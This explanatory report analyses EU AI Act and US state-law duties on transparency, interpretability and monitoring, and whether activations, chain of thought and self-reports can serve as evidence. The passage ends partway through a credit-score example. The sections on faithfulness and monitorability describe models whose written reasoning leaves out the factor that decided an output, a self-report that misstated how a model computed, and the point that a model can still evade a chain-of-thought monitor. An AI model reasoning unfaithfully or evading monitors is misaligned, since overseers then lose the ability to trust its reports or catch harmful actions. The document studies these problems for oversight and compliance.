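# Transparency, interpretability and monitoring duties for AI systems, and whether a model's internal signals can meet them

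## The duties, the evidence and the signals inside a model

Laws in several parts of the world now require companies that make or use certain artificial intelligence (AI) systems to document how those systems work, make their results understandable, monitor their performance after release and report serious failures. The broadest is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which the EU amended in July 2026. Some US states have passed narrower laws. Researchers have also found ways to read part of what happens inside an AI model while it runs. Those readings might help companies meet their duties or help regulators check that they have, but they might also mislead both.

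Suppose a woman applies for a job as a warehouse planner. The employer runs every application through a screening system bought from a software company. The system contains a large language model, a program trained on a lot of text to continue whatever text it receives. The system gives her CV 41 points out of 100, and the recruiter invites only applicants with 60 or more to an interview. She complains, a national regulator opens a case, and four parties want to know how the system reached its result.

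The applicant wants to know why she lost the job and whether she can contest it. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people in her position a right to an explanation, but Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, reads it as a right to learn what part the system played in the decision, not why her score was 41. On that reading, it might be enough to tell her that the score alone kept her off the shortlist and that nobody looked at her CV. The employer must decide how far to rely on hundreds of scores, so its staff need to know what the score measures, how often it is wrong and when to overrule it. An engineer at the software company needs to know what causes the system's scores in order to find faults, such as treating a two-year gap in employment as a lack of skill. The regulator has to judge whether the company designed and tested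 the system as the Act requires, and one applicant's score provides little evidence either way.

The Act addresses these needs in separate provisions. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) traces the Act's demands for explanation to its rules on technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV), information for users and human oversight (Articles 13 and 14), and the rights of affected people (Article 86). An explanation that satisfies one of these provisions can be useless under another.

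### Transparency, interpretability and explainability

People in this field use the terms transparency, interpretability and explainability loosely. In one workable division, transparency means that information about a system is available, such as its purpose, training data and accuracy. Interpretability means that a person can make sense of the system's output, and explainability means that someone can give the reasons for a particular output.

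A system can be transparent, interpretable and explainable to different degrees. Schnurr points out that the numerical values of a language model's billions of parameters specify the model completely, but knowing them does little to help anyone understand it. If the software company gave the employer those numbers, it would have disclosed the whole model, and the recruiter would still not know what to make of a score of 41. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Get Your Act Together*, distinguish interpretability from explainability using a simple formula that predicts a country's future population from past figures. A reasonably skilled user can see how the data lead to the prediction, so the formula is interpretable. They say it is not yet explainable, because a layperson won't understand its weights until some further method turns them into an intelligible statement of reasons.

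Other sources define these terms differently. Schnurr reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology links transparency to "what happened" in a system, explainability to "how" it made a decision and interpretability to "why". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use explainability and interpretability as synonyms in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*.

The European Commission's *Article 3*, its online copy of the Act's definitions, has 68 entries but none for interpretability, explainability or transparency, though Article 13 lists information that a company must hand over. The amending law of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not add any of these definitions. The only new entries in Article 3 define small and mid-sized companies, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a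 law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text.

Part of the trouble is that lawyers and engineers use the same terms differently. Gyevnar and colleagues, writing about the draft Act, observed that researchers on explanation methods treat transparency as a property of an algorithm, while the law treats it as a quality of the interactions between a system and the people around it, and mostly as a way to hold someone accountable. So a company that writes "our system is explainable" in its file has not made a claim a regulator can check. It still has to say which outputs it can explain, to whom, and how it tested the explanations.

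### Who carries the duties

The Act assigns duties by role. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The software company is the provider of the screening system, and the employer is the deployer. Schnurr notes that a deployer which puts its own name on a high-risk system may become a provider of it, so an employer that rebrands a purchased screening tool may take on far more duties than it expected.

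A high-risk AI system is one whose use or product group is subject to the Act's strictest requirements. Schnurr lists employment, education and critical infrastructure among the uses, and machinery, toys and medical devices among the products. The classification depends on the use and has little to do with how sophisticated the technology is. A CV screener falls in a high-risk field, but a tool that uses the same language model to draft the company newsletter does not.

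The language model inside the screener may come from yet another company. It is a general-purpose AI model if it can do many different tasks and other companies can build it into many different products. A modest model that translates, summarises and drafts letters is one example, and its developer has its own duties as the model's provider. A general-purpose model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and its failures could therefore do large-scale damage, for instance to public health or security. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the kind of model this definition describes.

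### External evidence and internal signals

Most of what a regulator looks at comes from outside the model. Design documents record what the provider meant to build and which data it used. Test results record how the system performed, ideally on applicants like those it will assess. Logs are records the system makes automatically as it runs, such as when a CV went in, what score came out and which recruiter opened it. Incident records cover what went wrong after release.

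The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of Union law that protects fundamental rights. A screener that unlawfully disadvantages one group of applicants could fall under the last category even if no one is physically hurt. To detect such incidents, providers carry out post-market monitoring, the systematic collection and analysis of information about a system after its release.

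All this evidence is external, meaning that a person can collect and check it without knowing anything about the model's inner workings. Agents are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps by operating other software. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that compliance for agents will depend more on reconstructing inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes than on the agent's written reasoning.

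An internal signal is information from a model's processing or from the model's own account of that processing. There are three kinds: the numbers the model computes as it works (its activations), the reasoning it writes out before it answers (its chain of thought) and its statements about itself (its self-reports). When the screener scores the CV, the software first cuts the CV and the scoring instructions into short pieces of text called tokens. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the ones before. The last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model writes all its text this way, including its chain of thought and self-reports.

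Activations are the intermediate values that the model's layers compute. A single run on a CV produces an enormous number of them, and they differ from one CV to the next, while the model's parameters stay fixed after training. No single activation means much to a human reader, so researchers have to analyse many of them together. Probes and circuits are both part of that analysis.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from a model's activations. For example, they might record activations while the model gives honest and dishonest answers, then train the probe to tell the two apart. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model used it to produce its answer.

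A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim accounts for one behaviour. They usually look for it by switching components off or altering their activations and checking whether the behaviour changes. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) cautions that these explanations can mislead when key validity checks are missing.

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. In the screener, this text might go through the applicant's qualifications, compare them with the job description and arrive at a score of 41. The score can depend on these tokens, because they come before it and feed into each later run of the model, but it need not.

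A self-report is a statement by a model about its own behaviour, reasoning or internal state. If the recruiter types "Why did you give her 41?", the reply is a self-report. The model generates the reply after the score, so the reply cannot have shaped the score, and it does so by the same process as any other text. Self-reports can be wrong. Barez and colleagues recount that when Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, added 36 and 59, its self-report described carrying digits, but an analysis of its internal features had found that it also used a kind of lookup table.

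Some of these signals are harder to get than others. The recruiter can get a self-report by asking for one. But most interpretability methods need direct access to a model's parameters and activations, as *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) points out, and developers of the most advanced models often keep both private. Developers also have reasons to withhold the full chain of thought, because competitors could train their own models on it. If the software company rents its language model, both it and the employer may be unable to inspect the activations behind the 41, and the regulator would have to turn to the model's provider.

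### Judging a signal

The quality of a model's account of itself depends partly on its faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation or chain of thought matches the computation that produced the output. For Barez and colleagues, a faithful account must name the factors that mattered and correctly describe how they worked together, but it need not mention every calculation.

In the paper's example, a model calculates the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. It finds the third side, 13 cm, and adds the three sides to get 30. If someone inserts a false statement into the question saying that the sides add up to 32, the model may write the same steps, end on 32 and never mention the statement. Its answer then did not depend on the written reasoning (a failure of what the paper calls causal dependence), and the reasoning left out the factor that mattered (a failure of completeness).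 The paper also requires causal relevance, which a step lacks if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged.

The paper is inconsistent about its fourth condition, soundness, which requires the reasoning to be correct by normal standards. It first grants that soundness is not strictly necessary, because a model can reason badly, but then counts all four conditions as necessary. The first position seems better for legal purposes. If the screener marked the applicant down for a gap in employment, the regulator needs an account that includes the gap, even if it was a poor reason.

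The engineer can check whether the chain of thought is faithful without access to the model's internals. The engineer deletes only the gap from the CV and reruns the system many times, because scores can vary by chance. If the typical score rises from 41 to 63 and the original chain of thought never mentioned the gap, the chain of thought was unfaithful about the factor that decided the case.

Monitorability is a different property, the degree to which an observer can predict or detect a model's behaviour from what the observer is shown. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, treat faithfulness as only one of five conditions for useful monitoring. They warn that a model can do well on tests of readability and faithfulness and still evade the monitor, which may be a person or another AI model. A chain of thought can also be unfaithful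 and still help a monitor. If it leaves out half of what mattered but mentions the applicant's age, a reviewer has something to follow up. Monitorability can also change from one model to the next. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI disclosed a substantial decrease for GPT-6 Astra compared with its earlier models.

A monitor's detection rate is the share of harmful cases it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags by mistake. Davies and Bearman ask developers to publish the inverse of the detection rate, which is the share of harmful behaviours the monitor misses. Both rates are needed to judge performance, because a monitor that flags everything has a perfect detection rate but also flags every harmless case.

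A monitor with a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate can still provide weak evidence when violations are rare. Suppose the screener handles 10,000 applications and lets an unlawful factor affect 100 of them, and a monitor has a detection rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. The monitor flags 90 of the 100 affected applications and 495 of the other 9,900, so only about 15 percent of the 585 flagged applications involve the unlawful factor. A flag is useful because it raises the probability of a violation from 1 percent to about 15 percent, but it is still probably wrong about any given applicant.

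The question is when an internal signal proves that a provider or deployer has met or broken a duty, when it is only a lead for further inquiry, and when it is neither. A signal counts as proof only if it bears on the fact that decides whether the duty was met, and someone has shown that it is reliable for this system and for similar cases. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) urges regulators to demand evidence of this kind, namely that a tool helps people find and correct errors. A chain of thought that mentions the gap in employment is a lead, and the repeated runs with the gap deleted can confirm it or rule it out. Some readings of a model's activations may not even be leads. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) derived statements for a provider's technical documentation from circuits in GPT-2 small, an old and very small language model. Most pairs of equally defensible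 analysis settings led to different statements, so what a provider filed would depend on its analyst's choice of settings.

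## Which duties apply, to whom and from when

To find out what the AI Act requires of it, a company has to determine, in order, whether its product is a system or a model, which risk class the product falls in, which role the company has, and when the rules for that combination start to apply.

Article 2 of the Act, which Osborne Clarke reproduces as amended, covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people in the EU use their system's output. A Texan firm whose system scores applicants for a warehouse in Rotterdam therefore has to comply. The Act excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, and systems built purely for scientific research. It also excludes free and open-source systems, unless they are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice or fall under the disclosure rules of Article 50.

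### From the product to the duty

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The CV screener meets this definition. A filter that rejects every CV without a forklift licence, because a recruiter wrote that rule, probably doesn't, since it infers nothing. The language model inside the screener is not a system by itself, because it can't be used to screen CVs until someone adds scoring instructions and an interface. The model's developer owes only the duties for models, unless it also sells a system, such as a chatbot.

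The next step is to check the system against the prohibitions in Article 5, because documentation does not make a prohibited practice lawful. For example, an employer may not use AI to infer its workers' emotions from their faces, except for medical or safety reasons.

A system that passes this check can be high-risk in two ways. Its use may be listed in Annex III, which includes hiring and credit scoring. It may also be a product covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if that product needs a third-party assessment. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law of July 2026, narrowed the Annex I route. According to its recitals, a component that only assists the user, improves performance or adds convenience has no safety function. It can still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property.

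The Omnibus also removed machinery from the products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Schnurr's 2025 list of high-risk products includes machinery, so it needs correcting on this point.

Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems from high-risk classification if they pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its assessment before release and register the system in an EU database, and the authorities can ask to see the assessment. The CV screener is unlikely to qualify because its score decides who gets an interview.

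Third, one company can hold several roles. If the software company screens its own applicants with its own product, it is both provider and deployer. Its choice of model also affects who supervises it. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, generally supervises a system when the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the model. If the software company rents its model from an unrelated developer, a national authority supervises it.

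### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, postponed them because the technical standards and many national authorities were not ready. The table lists the main duties related to transparency, interpretability and monitoring, under the text consolidated on 27 July 2026.

| Duty | Who owes it | Article | Start date |
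|---|---|---|---|
| Support staff in learning to understand AI | Providers and deployers of AI systems | 4 | 2 February 2025 |
| Avoid prohibited practices | Providers and deployers | 5 | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for the new bans on non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material |
| Document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of training content | Providers of general-purpose models | 53 | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models on the market before 2 August 2025 |
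| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Providers of models with systemic risk | 55 | Same as Article 53 |
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI | Providers of interactive systems | 50(1) | 2 August 2026 |
| Put machine-readable marks on generated content | Providers of generative systems | 50(2) | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| Label deepfakes | Deployers | 50(4) | 2 August 2026 |
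| Keep technical documentation | Providers of high-risk systems | 11 | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Make output interpretable and supply instructions | Providers of high-risk systems | 13 | Same as Article 11 |
| Design the system for human oversight | Providers of high-risk systems | 14 | Same as Article 11 |
| Follow the instructions and assign people to oversee the system | Deployers of high-risk systems | 26 | Same as Article 11 |
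| Monitor after release and report serious incidents | Providers of high-risk systems | 72, 73 | In practice, same as Article 11 |
| Explain the system's part in a decision | Deployers of Annex III systems | 86 | In practice, 2 December 2027 |

The words "in practice" in the last two rows are an interpretation. Article 113, which sets the dates, postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III. Monitoring, incident reporting and the right to an explanation are in Chapter IX, so formally they have applied since the general start date of 2 August 2026. But they concern high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. On this reading, the woman whose CV scored 41 could not demand an Article 86 explanation in October 2026 and would have to rely on other law, such as data protection law.

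She might not get one later either. Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the rules started, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers a type and model of system, not just individual copies. If the software company lawfully sells one copy of the screener in November 2027, it can go on selling the same screener for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but a private employer has no such deadline.

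How long the exemption lasts therefore depends on what counts as a significant change. Recital 177 of the original Act equates it with a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment (its check that the system meets the Act's requirements) and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. This definition is hard to apply to a screener sold before the rules applied, because it may never have had such an assessment. A new colour scheme clearly wouldn't end the exemption, but swapping the language model for a newer one could change every score, so a cautious provider would assume that it does.

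Providers of general-purpose AI models have had duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrections and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Providers can use the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply.

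Older models have until 2 August 2027, according to the consolidated articles in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. This could cause trouble for the software company if it rents a model released in early 2025, because the developer may not have to give it documentation until four months before the screener's own rules start. A company in that position would benefit from asking for the documents in its contract. Once the duty applies, a company that builds on a model can report suspected infringements by the model's provider through a dedicated channel that the AI Office has opened, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

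### Article 50

Article 50 is also headed "transparency", but it covers whether people know that they are interacting with an AI or looking at something an AI made. Chatbots must identify themselves as AI, deployers must label deepfakes, and generated text, images, audio and video must carry marks that software can detect. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes a short grace period for marking, until 2 December 2026, for systems already on the market. A regulator checks these duties from the outside, by opening the chatbot to look for the notice or running a detector on an image to look for the mark. Some marking methods work during generation, by influencing the model's choice of tokens, but the test is still whether a detector can find the mark in the finished text. A model's activations, chain of thought and self-reports don't help with these checks,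 because they don't show whether the notice or the mark is there.

### Fines

*EU AI Act EUAI-Art.99-101*, a summary by the compliance vendor The Art of Service, lists the Act's three ceilings for fines on companies. The highest, €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, applies only to the practices that Article 5 prohibits. Transparency breaches have a ceiling of €15 million or 3 percent, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports for Article 50. The same ceiling applies to breaches of the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, and to the Commission's fines on providers of general-purpose models. Some papers on the Act wrongly apply the highest ceiling to transparency breaches.

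The lowest maximum fine, €7.5 million or 1 percent, is for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. This matters to anyone who plans to use internal signals as evidence. Suppose the regulator asks why the applicant scored 41, and the software company presents the model's own explanation as fact. If that explanation is wrong, the company might be fined for the answer, in addition to any fine for the screener.

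The higher of the two figures applies to most companies. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million for a breach in the middle tier. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies. The Omnibus extended this to small mid-caps, companies that have just outgrown that category, but not for prohibited practices. If the software company is a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, its maximum fine for a breach of Article 13 falls from €15 million to €3 million.

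Under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 99*, member states set the actual penalties within these limits and may use warnings and other non-monetary measures. Article 99 sets no ceiling for breaches of Article 86, so the penalty for refusing the applicant in the screening case an explanation will depend on national law. The Omnibus also made breaches of Article 25(4) punishable by a middle-tier fine. That provision requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. It could become the software company's best argument for getting more than a manual from its model's developer, though the high-risk start dates apply to it too.

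### Three state laws in the United States

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws with the same basic structure, which apply to developers of frontier models, the general-purpose models trained with the most computing power. The laws don't cover a hiring tool, however much harm it does to applicants. In the example, the developer of the language model might have duties under these laws, but the software company and the employer would not.

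California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must also cover how they protect their models' parameters from theft and use outside evaluators. If a developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

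When any frontier developer releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report with the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. None of this requires a developer to explain an individual output, so the applicant would learn nothing about her score from it.

New York's RAISE Act starts on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating in the state. The final law follows California's definition of a covered model, replacing the original bill's combination of a 10^26-operation limit and a training cost above $100 million (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).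 The duties again come in two tiers. Large developers must implement, publish and follow their frameworks, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models*. Developers must also file disclosures with the state. The New York Department of Financial Services, which normally supervises banks and insurers, can enforce the Act and write further rules, so the duties may become more detailed.

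Internal signals could enter these laws through the duty to adhere to a published framework. No state requires a developer to read its model's chain of thought. But if a large developer promises in its framework that a monitor will read the chain of thought whenever the model works on the developer's own code, the developer has to keep that promise or change the framework. This gives developers some reason to promise little, because a vague framework is easier to follow than a precise one and gives outsiders less to check.

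Illinois went further with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026. The Act "closely tracks" the definitions and thresholds of the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but it also requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* found no equivalent audit requirement in California or New York law at the time. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later. The duty to have a framework also starts a year later, according to the enrolled text in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*.

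The audit tests whether the developer complied, not whether its model is safe. An auditor could find that a developer fully followed a weak framework. The audit is more informative when the framework makes specific claims, such as that a monitor catches a stated share of harmful actions, because the auditor can ask for the test results behind the figure.

All three laws have low maximum penalties for companies of this size. California's is $1 million per violation, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the same cap for New York. Illinois allows up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and only its Attorney General can enforce the Act. By contrast, the AI Act could fine a developer with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million.

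### Federal pre-emption and the White House accord

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, which takes a court ruling or an act of Congress. New York finalised its law three months after the order, and Illinois passed its own two months after that, so a developer would be unwise to delay preparing in the hope of pre-emption.

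The federal alternative so far is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press (September 2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor provision resembles the Illinois requirement, but the accord is not legally enforceable.

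## Making the output of a high-risk system interpretable

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to make the system's output interpretable, but it does not specify how much insight into the system this takes. A provider could read this as a duty to explain how its model works internally, or to write a good manual. If the first reading is right, the software company in the screening example might have to give up language models, because nobody can yet fully explain how one arrives at a score.

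### Article 13

The European Commission's *Article 13*, the official online copy of the text as amended in July 2026, requires providers to make the operation of a high-risk system "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to make sense of its output and use it properly. The same paragraph ties the type and degree of transparency to the other duties of providers and deployers, such as the employer's duty to assign people to oversee the screener. How much transparency is sufficient therefore depends on what the deployer's staff have to do with the output, such as deciding whom to interview. Article 13 does not give the applicant a right to understand the system or its output.

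The second paragraph requires the instructions for use to be concise, complete, correct, clear and comprehensible to deployers. A manual that only the provider's engineers can follow does not meet this requirement, even if everything in it is true.

The third paragraph lists what the instructions must contain at a minimum. They must state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy that the deployer can expect and the metrics used to measure it. They must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce the accuracy or endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and the measures for human oversight, including any technical aids for interpreting the output. They must cover performance for particular groups of people only "when appropriate".

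Two items carry the condition "where applicable": the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output, and information that enables deployers to interpret the output. If the screener can highlight the passages of a CV that lowered the score, the instructions must describe that feature. If it has no such feature, the clause does not seem to oblige the software company to build one. But the general duty in the first paragraph of Article 13 has no such condition, so a screener that gives only a number, with nothing to help the recruiter interpret it, would still break the article.

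### Overseers, regulators and applicants

Article 14 is about the people who oversee the system while it is in use. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists what they must be able to do: understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, decide when not to use it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. The text of the article, as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, adds that they must be able to override or reverse an output. It mentions "the interpretation tools and methods available" only as an example of what overseers should take into account. Even with such tools, oversight isn't working if a recruiter can't recognise a bad score.

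The regulator relies mainly on the technical documentation, whose contents Annex IV prescribes. Point 2(b) requires the provider to describe the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is designed to optimise, and the relevance of the different parameters. Point 2(e) requires it to assess which oversight measures the system needs, including technical measures to help deployers interpret the output. The provider must therefore explain in writing why it considered its help for deployers adequate, and a regulator can check that reasoning against test results.

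The European Commission's *Annex IV* includes "the relevance of the different parameters" in the information it requires. This is easy to state for a formula with three weights, but a literal answer would be useless for a language model with billions of parameters. The information is required only "as applicable to the relevant AI system", which leaves room to describe the main inputs and the scoring instructions instead. Mahale's attempt to derive statements of relevance from circuits shows how hard it is to give a more ambitious answer.

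Schnurr points out that the instructions for use give deployers only part of the technical documentation, partly because they are written for different readers and partly because full details of the model or the test data could reveal trade secrets.

The European Commission's *Article 86* is the only one of these provisions that benefits the applicant directly. It lets a person demand an explanation from the deployer if the deployer based a decision on the output of an Annex III system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken".

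Schnurr reads Article 86 narrowly, as a right to learn what part the system played, which fits the first half of that duty better than the second. If the employer rejected everyone who scored below 60, the score was the main element of the decision, and an explanation that gives only the score leaves the applicant nothing to dispute. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, campaigned for the right and wants it to be broad, but the word "meaningful" in Article 86 supports its view.

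Articles 13 and 86 also leave a gap. Article 13 ties transparency to the duties in one section of the Act, and Article 86 is in a different chapter, so an employer could receive instructions that satisfy Article 13 and still lack the information to answer the applicant. A careful employer would require the software company, by contract, to supply that information.

### Mechanism or usable information

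The preamble offers some support for the view that the Act requires insight into the model's mechanism. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72* gives the opacity and complexity of some AI systems as the reason for the transparency rules, and it says deployers should understand how a system works. The engineering guide in aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* matches explainability techniques to several clauses of Article 13, but it presents them as ways to contribute to transparency and doesn't claim that the Act requires them.

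Schnurr argues for the other reading. He separates broad interpretability, which means understanding how a system works in general and where it fails, from narrow interpretability, which means understanding why it produced a particular output. He thinks the broad kind will usually satisfy Article 13, and that a provider needs methods for the narrow kind only where nothing else can reduce a serious risk. He cites Panigutti and colleagues, who concluded from the 2021 draft that the Act did not require explainable AI methods. Schnurr wrote for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank, and Amazon and Microsoft were among the members that supported the project. Both companies would benefit from a lighter duty, although CERRE states that the views are Schnurr's own.

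The wording of the articles supports Schnurr's reading. Article 13's stated purpose is for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and it doesn't prescribe a technique. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties. Two pages would bring the software company much closer to compliance than a full list of its model's parameters if they explained what the score measures, how often experienced recruiters disagree with it and which kinds of CV it tends to underrate.

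This reading is more demanding than it sounds, because the two pages must be correct. To warn recruiters that the screener underrates people with gaps in employment, the company must first discover that it does. It can do so by testing the screener on pairs of CVs, or perhaps by studying the model's internals. The Act leaves the choice to the provider.

### The Court of Justice on "the logic involved"

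An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision with significant effects rests solely on automated processing. Gyevnar and colleagues reported in 2023 that scholars still disputed whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. Some of the scholars they discuss feared the right would be illusory because people would receive some explanation but could not use it to contest anything.

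The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the first point in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The agency disclosed a score to her and said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court found this disclosure insufficient in 2019, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and CK sued again.

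The court in Vienna then asked an expert what the agency should have to disclose. The expert's list included the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the agency should also produce the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this. The score CK had received gave reason for suspicion, because it indicated very good credit.

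The Court of Justice held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation", but it did not adopt the expert's list. A controller, the body responsible for processing the data, must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to reach the result, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The controller must give an explanation even if the system is complex. The Court suggested that, for a profile like CK's, it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

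Under this ruling, an explanation under the GDPR has to be faithful as well as readable. The Court treated disclosure of the mechanism as a poor explanation, but the words "actually applied" also rule out a clear and plausible account of some other process. Dun & Bradstreet had described equal weighting and reported a good score, while the profile behind the refusal showed the opposite. The Court required the company to explain how it had reached that profile.

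Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. If a controller believes that an explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access in such cases, and the Court of Justice of the European Union found that rule incompatible with the GDPR. The national court still had to decide CK's own dispute (Court press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

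The judgment interprets the GDPR and is not binding on the meaning of Article 86. But both provisions use the word "meaningful", so a court might well apply the same reasoning to Article 86. The GDPR right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, while Article 86 covers any decision taken on the basis of the system's output, including one where a loan officer considered the score but decided for themselves. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

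### A credit score that explains itself

A simple example with invented numbers shows what a good explanation looks like. Suppose a bank buys a scoring system with three weights that the supplier fitted to past loans. The score is 0.5 times annual income in thousands of euros, minus 30 for each missed payment, plus 2 for each year at the current address. The bank approves applicants who score 0 or more.

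| | Average applicant | This applicant | Points per unit | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousand euros) | 40 | 30 | 0.5 | −5 |
| Missed payments | 0.5 | 2 | −30 | −45 |
| Years at address | 6 | 1 | 2 | −10 |
| Score | 17 | −43 | | −60 |

The last column is a feature attribution, which divides an output, or its distance from some reference, among the inputs. Each entry is the difference between this applicant and the average on that input, multiplied by the input's weight. The three entries add up exactly to the 60-point gap, and anyone can check them with a calculator.

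A counterfactual explanation instead describes a change to the input that would have led to a different result. With no missed payments, this applicant would score 17 and pass. (The average score is also 17, by coincidence.) With one missed payment, the score would be −13 and the application would still be refused. If the missed payments stayed the same, the applicant would need an income of €116,000 a year to pass.

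The supplier could design the system to show the loan officer this text:

> This applicant scores −43. The system recommends refusal for scores below 0, and the average applicant scores 17. Compared with that average, this applicant loses 45 points for missed payments, 10 for time at the current address and 5 for income. With one missed payment the score would be −13, and with none it would be 17. The payment record is worth checking before you refuse. The score does not take into account why someone missed a payment, such as a bank error or a stay in hospital.

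The bank could write to the applicant:

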